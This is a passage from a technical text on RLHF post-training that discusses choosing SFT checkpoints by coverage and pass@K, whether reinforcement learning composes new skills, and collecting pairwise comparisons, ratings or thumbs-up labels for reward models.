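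Everything in the table scales with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the best of eight answers gains 1.42, and an ordinary judge would prefer it to a fresh answer about 76% of the time. If it is only 0.2, the gain is 0.28 and the judge would prefer the best answer about 57% of the time. Real results will be lower, because these figures assume that the judge who picks from the eight always finds the best one. Labelers often disagree even about clear differences, and those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time.

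Averages can hide where the variation is. A model may answer factual questions the same way every time but write letters of very uneven quality, in which case it makes sense to buy comparisons only for the letters. Assuming a normal distribution can also mislead. If one answer in a hundred is excellent and the rest are alike, eight draws will include an excellent one only 8% of the time, so the test will usually show little even though more draws would find something worth learning.

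The judges' faults affect the result. If they like long answers, the test will count differences in length as differences in quality, so the developer should check whether the winning answers are simply the longer ones. If the judges do not check facts, they may pick whichever of the eight answers presents made-up claims most confidently.

When the test finds little variation, the developer still has to read the answers, because uniformly good and uniformly bad answers give the same result. If the answers are good, there is little to gain from preferences or anything else on those prompts. If they share a mistake, as the answers from Sagtani and Garg's model did, comparing them will not reveal a better one, and a few demonstrations of the correct answer are likely to help more. If they are nearly identical in wording, SFT may have narrowed the model too far, and the test is worth repeating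 at a higher temperature or with an earlier checkpoint.

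## Choosing the starting model

RLHF can make an answer more common only if the starting model already gives it occasionally. When a developer chooses between checkpoints, the one with the best average answer may therefore be a worse starting point than one that does less well on average but sometimes gives good answers to more of the prompts.

### Why good answers must already occur

Suppose a model gives a good answer to some prompt with probability $p$, and the algorithm samples a group of $K$ answers. The chance that at least one is good is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 8$ this is 7.7%, so every answer fails in about twelve groups out of thirteen. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from those groups. If $p$ is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 contains a good answer.

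The KL penalty sets a separate limit, because the optimal policy only reweights what the reference model can produce. If the reference model gives an answer one time in a million, and that answer earns a reward 5 higher than every other answer, then at β = 1 the optimal policy raises its probability by a factor of about $e^5$, or 148, to only 0.00015. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy would give the answer 99.8% of the time. But training starts from the reference model, and lowering β doesn't make that model more likely to sample the answer, which it must do before the algorithm can reward it.

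A graded reward can get around the problem by improving the model in stages. Suppose an excellent letter needs six qualities, and the model shows each of them independently in one letter out of ten. All six occur together in only one letter in a million, but a group of eight letters has a 57% chance of including at least one with any given quality. A reward that rises with each quality can therefore teach the qualities one by one, while a pass-or-fail reward for the whole set would teach almost nothing. Training on easier prompts can also improve answers to harder ones, since the same parameters produce both.

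### Coverage and pass@K

Coverage is the researchers' name for how much probability a model gives to the answers that training should reach. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, take a formal definition from earlier work by Fan Chen and colleagues, *The Coverage Principle*. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution that produced the demonstrations, which they assume includes good answers. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is

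$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

This is the share of the demonstrators' answers that the model underweights by a factor of at least $N$, so a lower value is better. The SFT loss depends on the average logarithm of the same ratio, and the two measures can rank models differently, as in this example with three good answers.

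| | Demonstrators | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.2 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Useless answers | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Loss above the minimum | 0 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Coverage profile at N = 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Model 2 puts a third of its probability on bad answers and has the worse loss, but it still produces every good answer fairly often, while Model 1 almost never produces answer C. If some users need C, reinforcement learning could improve Model 2 far more quickly than Model 1.

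Chen and colleagues proved that the profile determines how many samples one needs. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most one half, then $2N\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough for best-of-n sampling to come within $\mathrm{Cov}_N + \varepsilon$ of the demonstrators' average reward, where rewards range from 0 to 1. For $N = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 60 samples. In the worst case, many fewer samples would not be enough.

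Nobody knows $\pi_D$ for real text, so researchers measure pass@K instead. This is the chance that at least one of $K$ samples succeeds, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{pass@}K = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1-(1-p(x))^K\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's success rate on prompt $x$. Consider one model that solves every problem half the time and another that always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@16 is almost 100% for the first and still 50% for the second, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to work with. Lucky guesses can inflate the measure, as Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths*. On questions with four options, pure guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%.

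### How much supervised fine-tuning to do first

SFT can raise or lower coverage. It teaches the model answers that it almost never gave before, but it also shifts probability from other good answers to the demonstrated ones. Experiments on when to stop SFT have therefore had different results.

Some models barely improve with reinforcement learning unless they first go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) used up to 889,000 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations, and a program to check answers during reinforcement learning. Llama3.2-3B, a small general model, scored 2.1 out of 100 before either kind of training. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score to 3.0, SFT alone to 67.7, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning to 70.4.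 The model needed SFT, which produced nearly all of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B was much stronger at the start and reached about 71.5 with reinforcement learning alone before levelling off, while a long SFT run reached 76.9.

Skipping SFT can also damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, ran 400 steps of GRPO directly on Qwen-2.5-7B. The model's score rose from 7.7 to 12.3 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety test and from 33.9 to 15.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

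When SFT comes first, Ding and colleagues recommend continuing it until the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling. On Qwen2.5-7B, they switched to reinforcement learning at different points and fitted a curve to each run to estimate its ceiling, the score it would approach with unlimited further training. Switching after 70 exaFLOPs of SFT (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) gave a ceiling of 80.7, while switching after 698 exaFLOPs, when the loss had levelled off, gave 84.0. These ceilings are extrapolations, but the highest measured scores on Llama3.2-3B were also better for later switches (70.4) than for early ones (65.5). However, on a set of 102,000 easy problems, continuing SFT until the held-out loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum sharply lowered the ceiling.

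*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) suggests stopping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) earlier. It describes a simulated set of screens and icons in which a model must click from one page to another. Reinforcement learning began from five models that had gone through one to five epochs (passes over the data) of SFT. The one-epoch model started with a lower reward but learned faster and levelled off at the highest reward of the five. These rewards were measured during training, so they are weaker evidence than success on new tasks would be.

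Jin and colleagues did test new tasks, using the card game from the earlier dispute over whether SFT generalises, in which the values of the face cards change between training and test. Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while loss and accuracy under the original rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy, but only when it started from a middle range of SFT checkpoints. For their Llama model, that range was steps 420 to 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the original rule. At those success rates, most groups of answers contain both successes and failures.

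Their sweep with Qwen and GRPO shows the same pattern less clearly. SFT alone reached its best accuracy under the changed rule, 19.7%, at step 100. Reinforcement learning starting from step 800 raised accuracy from 14.1% back to 19.7%, but starting from step 1,300 it lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 8.6%. Differences of two or three points in such a sweep may be noise, but a nine-point fall is less likely to be. In a broader experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B, the average on six tests outside mathematics was highest before any SFT, at 46.4. It fell to 42.0 after SFT and rose only to 43.6 after reinforcement learning.

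Malladi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against choosing the checkpoint with the best score. Their method, TailSFT, records the model's loss on each demonstration at the start of training. In every batch, it skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen most since then, so that training concentrates on answers to which the model still assigns low probability. They trained OLMo-3 7B, an open model, with standard SFT and with TailSFT on three sets of coding demonstrations, then applied the same GRPO training to each resulting model. The scores below are percentages on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks with unit tests.

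| Demonstrations | Method | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Standard | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Magicoder | Standard | 55.4 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 54.6 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| BigCode | TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Standard | 58.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 55.8 | 82.4 | 76.3 |

Within each set of demonstrations, the start with the lower pass@1 finished ahead. Ranking all six starts by pass@16 gives their exact finishing order, whereas ranking them by pass@1 puts the third-place finisher last. Six runs of one model on one benchmark cannot establish a general rule, but the results are what one would expect if coverage matters more than the average answer.

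Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with a different method in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their method stops raising the probability of a demonstrated token once it is 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.0 on six mathematics benchmarks after this training and 48.0 after standard SFT. After reinforcement learning, the averages were 53.3 and 52.4 respectively. They attribute the reversal to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, which standard SFT reduced with every epoch. The differences are only about a point, although a Llama model showed the same reversal.

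### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement may come from what "more SFT" means. Ding and colleagues used it to mean more training on a very large collection of solutions from a stronger model, while in *GUI Exploration Lab* it meant more epochs on the same data. New solutions can expand what the model can produce, whereas repetition mostly raises the probability it assigns to answers it has already seen. This explanation fits Ding and colleagues' finding that severe overfitting was harmful, since the harm occurred on one of their smaller datasets.

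A checkpoint can gain more from reinforcement learning and still finish lower. In experiments by Ding and colleagues on a difficult subset of GPQA, switching early to reinforcement learning brought a large gain but a final score of 51, while the saturated checkpoint gained almost nothing and finished at 57. Studies that report gains can therefore favour a different starting checkpoint from studies that report final scores.

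Ding and colleagues suggest that other researchers saw SFT damage generalisation because they started with instruction-tuned models, while Ding's team started with pretrained ones. But Jin and colleagues also describe their models as pretrained, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The narrowness of the card game seems a more likely cause. A model can master the game's original rule by learning habits that fail under the new one, but it is harder to master hundreds of thousands of varied mathematics problems that way.

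Held-out loss may be a good guide to which data to use but a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Ding and colleagues compared different sets of demonstrations and found a correlation of −0.92 between the lowest loss reached in SFT and the final ceiling. Malladi and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same demonstrations and found that TailSFT can improve coverage while worsening the loss. Qu reports that Feiyang Kang and colleagues found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) that held-out loss and pass@K at large K both predicted the final result much better than SFT accuracy did.

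Coverage could explain all of these results if it rises while the model is learning new solutions from SFT and falls once SFT mainly repeats solutions the model has already seen. A proper test would measure pass@K throughout two SFT runs, one with plentiful new data and one with repeated data, and then train every checkpoint with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### Amplifying old abilities or composing new ones

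If reinforcement learning can only make answers the model already gives more common, the starting model determines what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for something close to this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Qu, they found that models trained with reinforcement learning did much better than their pretrained originals on the first attempt, but the originals often caught up when allowed many attempts. Training seemed to make rare successes reliable without enabling the model to solve new problems.

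In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) replied that the result depends on what the model learned beforehand. They used invented biographies to train Qwen-2.5-1.5B on two separate skills, recalling facts from memory and reading facts in the prompt. The target task needed both. For example, the model had to find the occupation of a magazine editor's business partner when the prompt named the editor and the model had memorised the rest. Another model, trained directly on such combined questions, scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but only 18% on chains with a relation it had never practised.

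Reinforcement learning on the combined questions nearly doubled the scores of the model trained on the two separate skills. Models already trained on 10% or 20% of the combined data started with similar scores but gained almost nothing, so models with equal scores can have different training histories. Cheng and colleagues then drew up to 512 answers per question. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from separate skills still scored well above its earlier version at 512 attempts, while the model that started from combined questions lost its lead over its earlier version by 32. They concluded that reinforcement learning creates new skills when the model starts from separate skills and amplifies existing ones when it starts from combined questions.

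The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new skills is weaker than it sounds. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts has a pass@512 of only about 10%, so a gap at 512 attempts doesn't show whether the ability is absent or just rare. The model with separate skills also solved 24% to 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

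Qu tested what happens when the starting model produces no correct answers. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 47120 into 71204 and then 01204. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly but never practised combining them. On 150 held-out problems that required both, no model solved any problem in 64 attempts. After identical GRPO training, two of the three still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48%. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO, and those few successes were apparently enough for learning to begin.

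After 100 demonstrations of the mixture, Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models that had been stuck, solved 6% of problems on the first attempt, and GRPO raised this to 45%. Its pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so training enabled it to solve many problems that it had previously failed to solve in 64 attempts. After 300 demonstrations, GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 75% to 99%, but pass@64 rose less, from 89% to 100%. Reinforcement learning therefore looked more like amplification the better the model was at the start.

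These results narrow the dispute. Learning from a pass-or-fail reward has to start from successes that the model samples, so in that sense it amplifies what the model can already do. But what the model learns from those successes can carry over to problems it had not been observed to solve, and it may then combine skills in ways it previously could not. How far this extends beyond invented tasks is unsettled. Jin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly recovered abilities that SFT had eroded. Qu reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) found gains even at large K when they applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pretraining, but that it mostly narrowed the distribution when SFT came first.

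### How far this carries over to human preferences

Almost all of this evidence comes from verifiable rewards. In the one exception, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then applied DPO. After standard SFT, the model had a win rate of 17.9% on Arena-Hard, an automatic test of chat answers, and DPO raised it to 26.5%. With their gentler form of SFT, the win rate was lower before DPO (11.4%) but higher after it (36.4%). AlpacaEval 2 showed a similar reversal.

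This result is encouraging but limited evidence that the best-scoring starting model can be the wrong choice. People did not judge the answers. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so the experiment does not show whether the model could find good answers by sampling. Zhu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that standard SFT had already made the preferred answers likely and the rejected ones rare, leaving DPO little contrast to learn from.

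With any reward, the starting model must sometimes produce good answers, because no algorithm can reinforce an answer that never appears. Training with a reward model has no sharp threshold at zero successes, since the reward model gives eight bad letters eight slightly different scores. These differences help if they are real, as with the six qualities above. If they are mostly noise, GRPO can make matters worse, because it usually divides by the spread of scores within the group and so treats a trivial difference between bad answers like a large one.

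For ordinary chat, a competent SFT model probably gives acceptable answers to most prompts already, and the problem is more often that its answers have become too alike. OpenAI chose the InstructGPT starting model by its reward-model score, which measured the average quality of the answers but not their variety. The studies of mathematics and code suggest checking both, but they cannot show how many epochs of SFT a chat model needs.

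### Checking a candidate checkpoint

The developer should save several checkpoints from the SFT run, including an early one, and draw perhaps 64 answers from each on a few hundred of the prompts that reinforcement learning will use. The Gemma result shows why the prompts should come from the training set, since its held-out score gave no hint that it could learn. If $c$ of $n$ answers to a prompt succeed, an unbiased estimate of pass@K is

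$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

The most useful number is the share of groups that would contain both a success and a failure, because a pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal in the other groups. With 2 successes in 64 samples, for example, a group of eight drawn from them would contain both 24% of the time. If two checkpoints have similar pass@1, the one with the higher pass@K is probably the better choice.

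It also helps to compare each checkpoint with the model before SFT, prompt by prompt. Malladi and colleagues take the problems that the earlier model could sometimes solve, estimate pass@16 on each from its pass@1, and divide the total decrease after SFT by the total increase. A ratio above 1 means SFT has removed more coverage on those problems than it has added. TailSFT improved coverage in 10 of the 11 cases where the ratio was above 1, and made almost no difference in the other. The developer could also try an earlier checkpoint or more varied demonstrations.

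For preference tasks, success needs a definition, such as beating a fixed and fairly good answer to the same prompt. A judge who wrongly passes 5% of bad answers will pass at least one in 56% of groups of sixteen bad answers, so a second judge should confirm the winners. When a program checks the answers, someone should read a sample of those that pass to see whether the reasoning supports the final answer.

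If a checkpoint almost never succeeds on an important kind of prompt, the developer can give it the first few steps of a correct answer and see whether it can finish. If it can, it probably has the skills but cannot combine them unaided, and some demonstrations of whole answers may be enough. If it still fails, it may lack a necessary skill, and more SFT or further pretraining on that skill should come before any reinforcement learning.

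The last check is to run reinforcement learning briefly on the two or three best candidates, using the same prompts and settings, and to test safety and general knowledge before and after. The trial should be long enough for a candidate that starts with lower reward to overtake the others. In both *TailSFT* and *GUI Exploration Lab*, the starting model that finished best had the lower reward at first, so a developer who stopped after the first few updates would have chosen the wrong one.

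## Collecting comparisons, and whether they must be pairwise

Once the developer has a starting model, people have to judge its answers. They usually compare them in pairs, but they could rate each answer, give it a thumbs up or down, rank several answers, or say how much better one answer is than another. Lambert named pairwise data in the first condition as the signal that supervised training cannot use, but the important information may be that some answers are worse than others, however people express it.

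### Why people compare instead of rating

Rating answers and comparing them are both easier than writing them, but comparisons have the advantage that raters don't need to share a scale. Suppose a harsh rater would give answer A 3 out of 5 and answer B 2, while a lenient rater would give A 5 and B 4. Both think A is better. If the harsh rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4, and a reward model trained on those ratings learns the wrong order.

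Adding raters helps only if the harsh and lenient ones are spread evenly over the answers. The developer could also subtract each rater's average score from their ratings, but this takes many ratings per person and fails if a rater's standards change over time. When one person compares both answers, their harshness affects both equally and cancels out.

Comparisons can be more accurate even when a single person makes all the judgements. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate a set of numbers or to say which number was larger in pairs of the same items. They converted the estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive estimates from the same person was higher. Five of the tasks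 had known answers.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when estimating | Median time comparing | Median time estimating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

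Differences in harshness cannot explain these errors, because each estimate was compared only with others from the same person. People apparently don't compare two things by first putting a number on each. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up paper, uses such experiments to reject the argument that ratings must be at least as informative as comparisons because anyone can convert ratings into comparisons. The times are weaker evidence, since showing items in pairs probably also reduced the number of questions.

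Comparing had a smaller advantage over rating in the remaining two tasks, judging product taglines and the relevance of image-search results, which are the closest to judging a chatbot's answers. Neither task has known correct answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people contradicted one another. For taglines, the rate was 29% when comparing and 31% when rating, and for search results it was 22% and 27%.

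A comparison also conveys only one bit, while a rating can convey several. Shah and colleagues therefore combined the judgements of five people at a time and tested how well each method recovered the true numbers. Comparisons had about half the squared error of ratings for distances (0.17 against 0.33) but about the same error for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35), where they had been only slightly more accurate before the judgements were combined. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The error of both methods shrinks at the same rate as data accumulates, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, not on the budget. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both on a few items whose true values are known.

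### What comparisons determine

If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\ln 3\approx 1.1.$$

These gaps add up. If people also prefer B to C 75% of the time, A scores 2.2 more than C, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 90% of the time even if nobody has compared them. A developer can test the model by collecting a few of these missing comparisons.

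The percentages are hard to measure. Even if 75 out of 100 people choose A, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6, and most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. The reward model therefore has to estimate the gap from people's judgements of similar answers.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot show whether both answers are terrible, or whether the better answer to one prompt is as good as the worse answer to another. They depend only on the gaps between scores, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves those gaps unchanged.

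### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Real preferences can form a cycle. People might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is friendlier, each time by 70% to 30%. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that minimizing the usual reward-model loss then gives the closest Bradley–Terry model, as measured by the KL divergence between the real and predicted preferences, averaged over pairs according to how often they appear in the data.

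So the choice of pairs can change the ranking. If the data contains all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. With the same preferences, if 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and 10% are between each of the other pairs, the best scores are about 0.34 for A, 0 for C and −0.34 for B. The fitted model then predicts that people prefer A to C 58% of the time, when in fact they prefer C 70% of the time. It also ranks C above B, although people usually prefer B.

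More data does not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on up to 131,072 simulated comparisons. The average error in the predicted percentages fell to 2.8 points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, but was still 6.6 points when they did not, even though the learned scores had come close to the best possible fit. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources. Pukdee and colleagues suggest being more suspicious of it when someone has produced the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

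Pooling comparisons from different prompts or people causes another problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a model that has several ways of answering and cannot always tell which suits a prompt. Suppose it has three, which produce answers of the following quality.

| Way of answering | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
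| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

C is best on average, but A beats each of the others on two of the three prompts. If the model must use one method for all three and learns only from error-free comparisons, it will choose A. In this setting, standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by the total number of rivals that voters place below them. Three people whose preferences differed in the same way would produce the same result.

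Zhao and colleagues proved that this can happen with any starting model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free. For some definition of quality, the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering. This is a worst case, and real raters' errors can reduce the shortfall. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the scores in the table, they choose A over C only 73% of the time on the first two prompts, where the difference is slight, and almost never on the third. Overall they prefer A to C 49% of the time, and C comes out first. Zhao and colleagues accept that errors can reveal the strength of preferences in this way, but doubt that real errors follow a known pattern.

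Their main practical concern is reasoning, where a cautious method that checks its own steps may resemble C. They took 50 questions from mathematics and reasoning tests and found two correct answers to each, one in which the model reconsidered a step and one in which it did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Raters may therefore penalise useful habits, but the result probably overstates the problem. Requiring both answers to be correct excluded cases in which reconsidering a step had corrected the answer, where a rater who checked the result would have preferred the cautious method.

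Raters can avoid some of this loss by calling nearly equal answers a tie. In the table, A's narrow wins over C would become ties, so C would win. A few numerical ratings also help. Zhao and colleagues cite a result showing that the shortfall stays within a constant factor if the number of ratings grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of ways of answering.

### Do ratings work as well?

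The fairest test of ratings against comparisons collected both on the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia had three to five people judge each pair. Each person first rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but not declare a tie. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

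The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on either the ratings or the comparisons. A model trained on ratings learns to predict the rating by minimizing squared error. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which a reward model should score the better answer higher.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
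| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

With about 3,000 test pairs, the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little if the training uses all the information in the labels. The two kinds of label also contained slightly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still had a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which may be why training on both gave the best score.

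In this experiment, though, the same person rated both answers with both in view, so the rater's harshness mostly cancelled out, as it does in a comparison. The two formats therefore agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in ratings. The experiment does not test what happens when different people, some harsher than others, rate single answers, which could give worse results.

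Developers can also use ratings to filter demonstrations. A score of 4 from the ratings model means that the answer is fully helpful, so they can discard everything below some threshold. The best model trained on comparisons scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, a scale with no such threshold.

### Thumbs up or down

A chat service can collect thumbs up and thumbs down from its users far more cheaply than comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed a training method for such labels in *KTO* (2024), named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. It trains the policy directly, without a reward model. As *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the method to code, writes it out, KTO compares each answer with a reference point:

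$$r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if it is bad}.\end{cases}$$

Training raises $v$. Here $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and $z_0$ is its average over the policy's own answers. Training therefore makes good answers gain more than the average and bad ones less. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ allow for unequal numbers of answers labelled good and bad, and *SLIME* (2026) notes that they can handle extreme imbalances.

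To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs, labelling each preferred answer good and each rejected one bad. KTO did as well as DPO or better, even without information about which answers had been paired. They had expected single labels to be weaker, so that more of them would be needed to compensate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues think one reason is that KTO largely ignores labels that strongly contradict the policy. With β = 1, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 for a good answer at the reference point but only 0.007 for one that is 5 nats below it. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs the policy ranks most wrongly. Ignoring labels that contradict the policy helps when they are mistakes, but KTO learns too little from them when they are correct but difficult. In that case, they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

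They also show that when labels contradict each other, the optimal DPO policy can give the less popular answer more often. If 60% of people prefer answer A to B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. With β = 1 and a starting model that gives B ten times as often as A, the optimal policy still gives B about 6.7 times as often. But this follows from the KL penalty, so RLHF with a separate reward model and the same β would have the same optimum.

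The result shows that the training loss does not need pairs, but the good and bad labels came from comparisons, so it leaves open whether people can judge answers without comparing them. A user who presses thumbs down has to decide how good an answer should be, and users will set that threshold differently, as harsh and lenient raters do.

### Rankings and the strength of a preference

Ranking several answers produces many pairs, but the pairs are not independent judgements. In some of InstructGPT's data, raters ranked nine answers, which form 36 pairs. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. One badly misplaced answer can also reverse up to eight pairs. However, ranking saves reading time, since the rater reads nine answers instead of 72.

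Rankings are usually modeled with the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each remaining answer's chance of being picked next is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. For answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

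Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use the same model to learn how strong each preference is. They rank the comparisons themselves from strongest to weakest and train the reward model to give the stronger ones larger score gaps. Only the order matters, so the measure of strength can be fairly crude. They tried three measures on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and ran each version 30 times.

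Agreement among the four people worked best. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. People's statements that a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The time people took to answer did not help, perhaps because they also had to write justifications. Using agreement reduces the number of pairs needed but not the number of labels, since the developer has to pay several people to judge each pair.

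Weighting by strength added 1.2 points in Nvidia's study, which appears to conflict with the weak result for stated strength. The difference may arise because Wang and colleagues averaged at least three people's statements for most pairs. One response then counts as "much better" than the other only if several people agree that it is, so their measure of strength is partly a measure of agreement.

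The evidence supports a broader version of Lambert's condition. Comparisons, low ratings and thumbs down, unlike demonstrations, all indicate which of the model's own answers are worse than others. The loss can use this information in any of these forms. The pairwise format mainly helps raters, because they can judge two answers against each other instead of against an absolute standard they may not share.

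### Choosing which answers to compare

A reward model learns most about the kinds of answers people have compared. In the same 2026 paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested them on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also measured connectivity, which is low if the training comparisons barely cover some of the ways the test answers differ.

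| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, which probably explains why reward models trained on them did less well on general questions, despite the datasets' large score gaps. The table covers only four datasets, which differ in quality, so it cannot separate the effect of connectivity from other causes. It does support the usual advice to collect comparisons on the intended prompts, between answers from the policy that the reward model will train. As that policy changes, its new answers will need new labels.

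The same idea explains why comparing only the best and worst answers can be harmful. Suppose all but one of the comparisons are within two separate groups of answers. That one comparison alone determines the gap between the groups, so if it is judged carelessly, every score in one group shifts relative to the other. Shah and colleagues show that the squared error in this case can grow with the cube of the number of items, compared with the square when the comparisons are well spread. A few comparisons per item are enough if they link the whole set. Answers to different prompts are never compared directly, so a reward model has to link them through the features they share.

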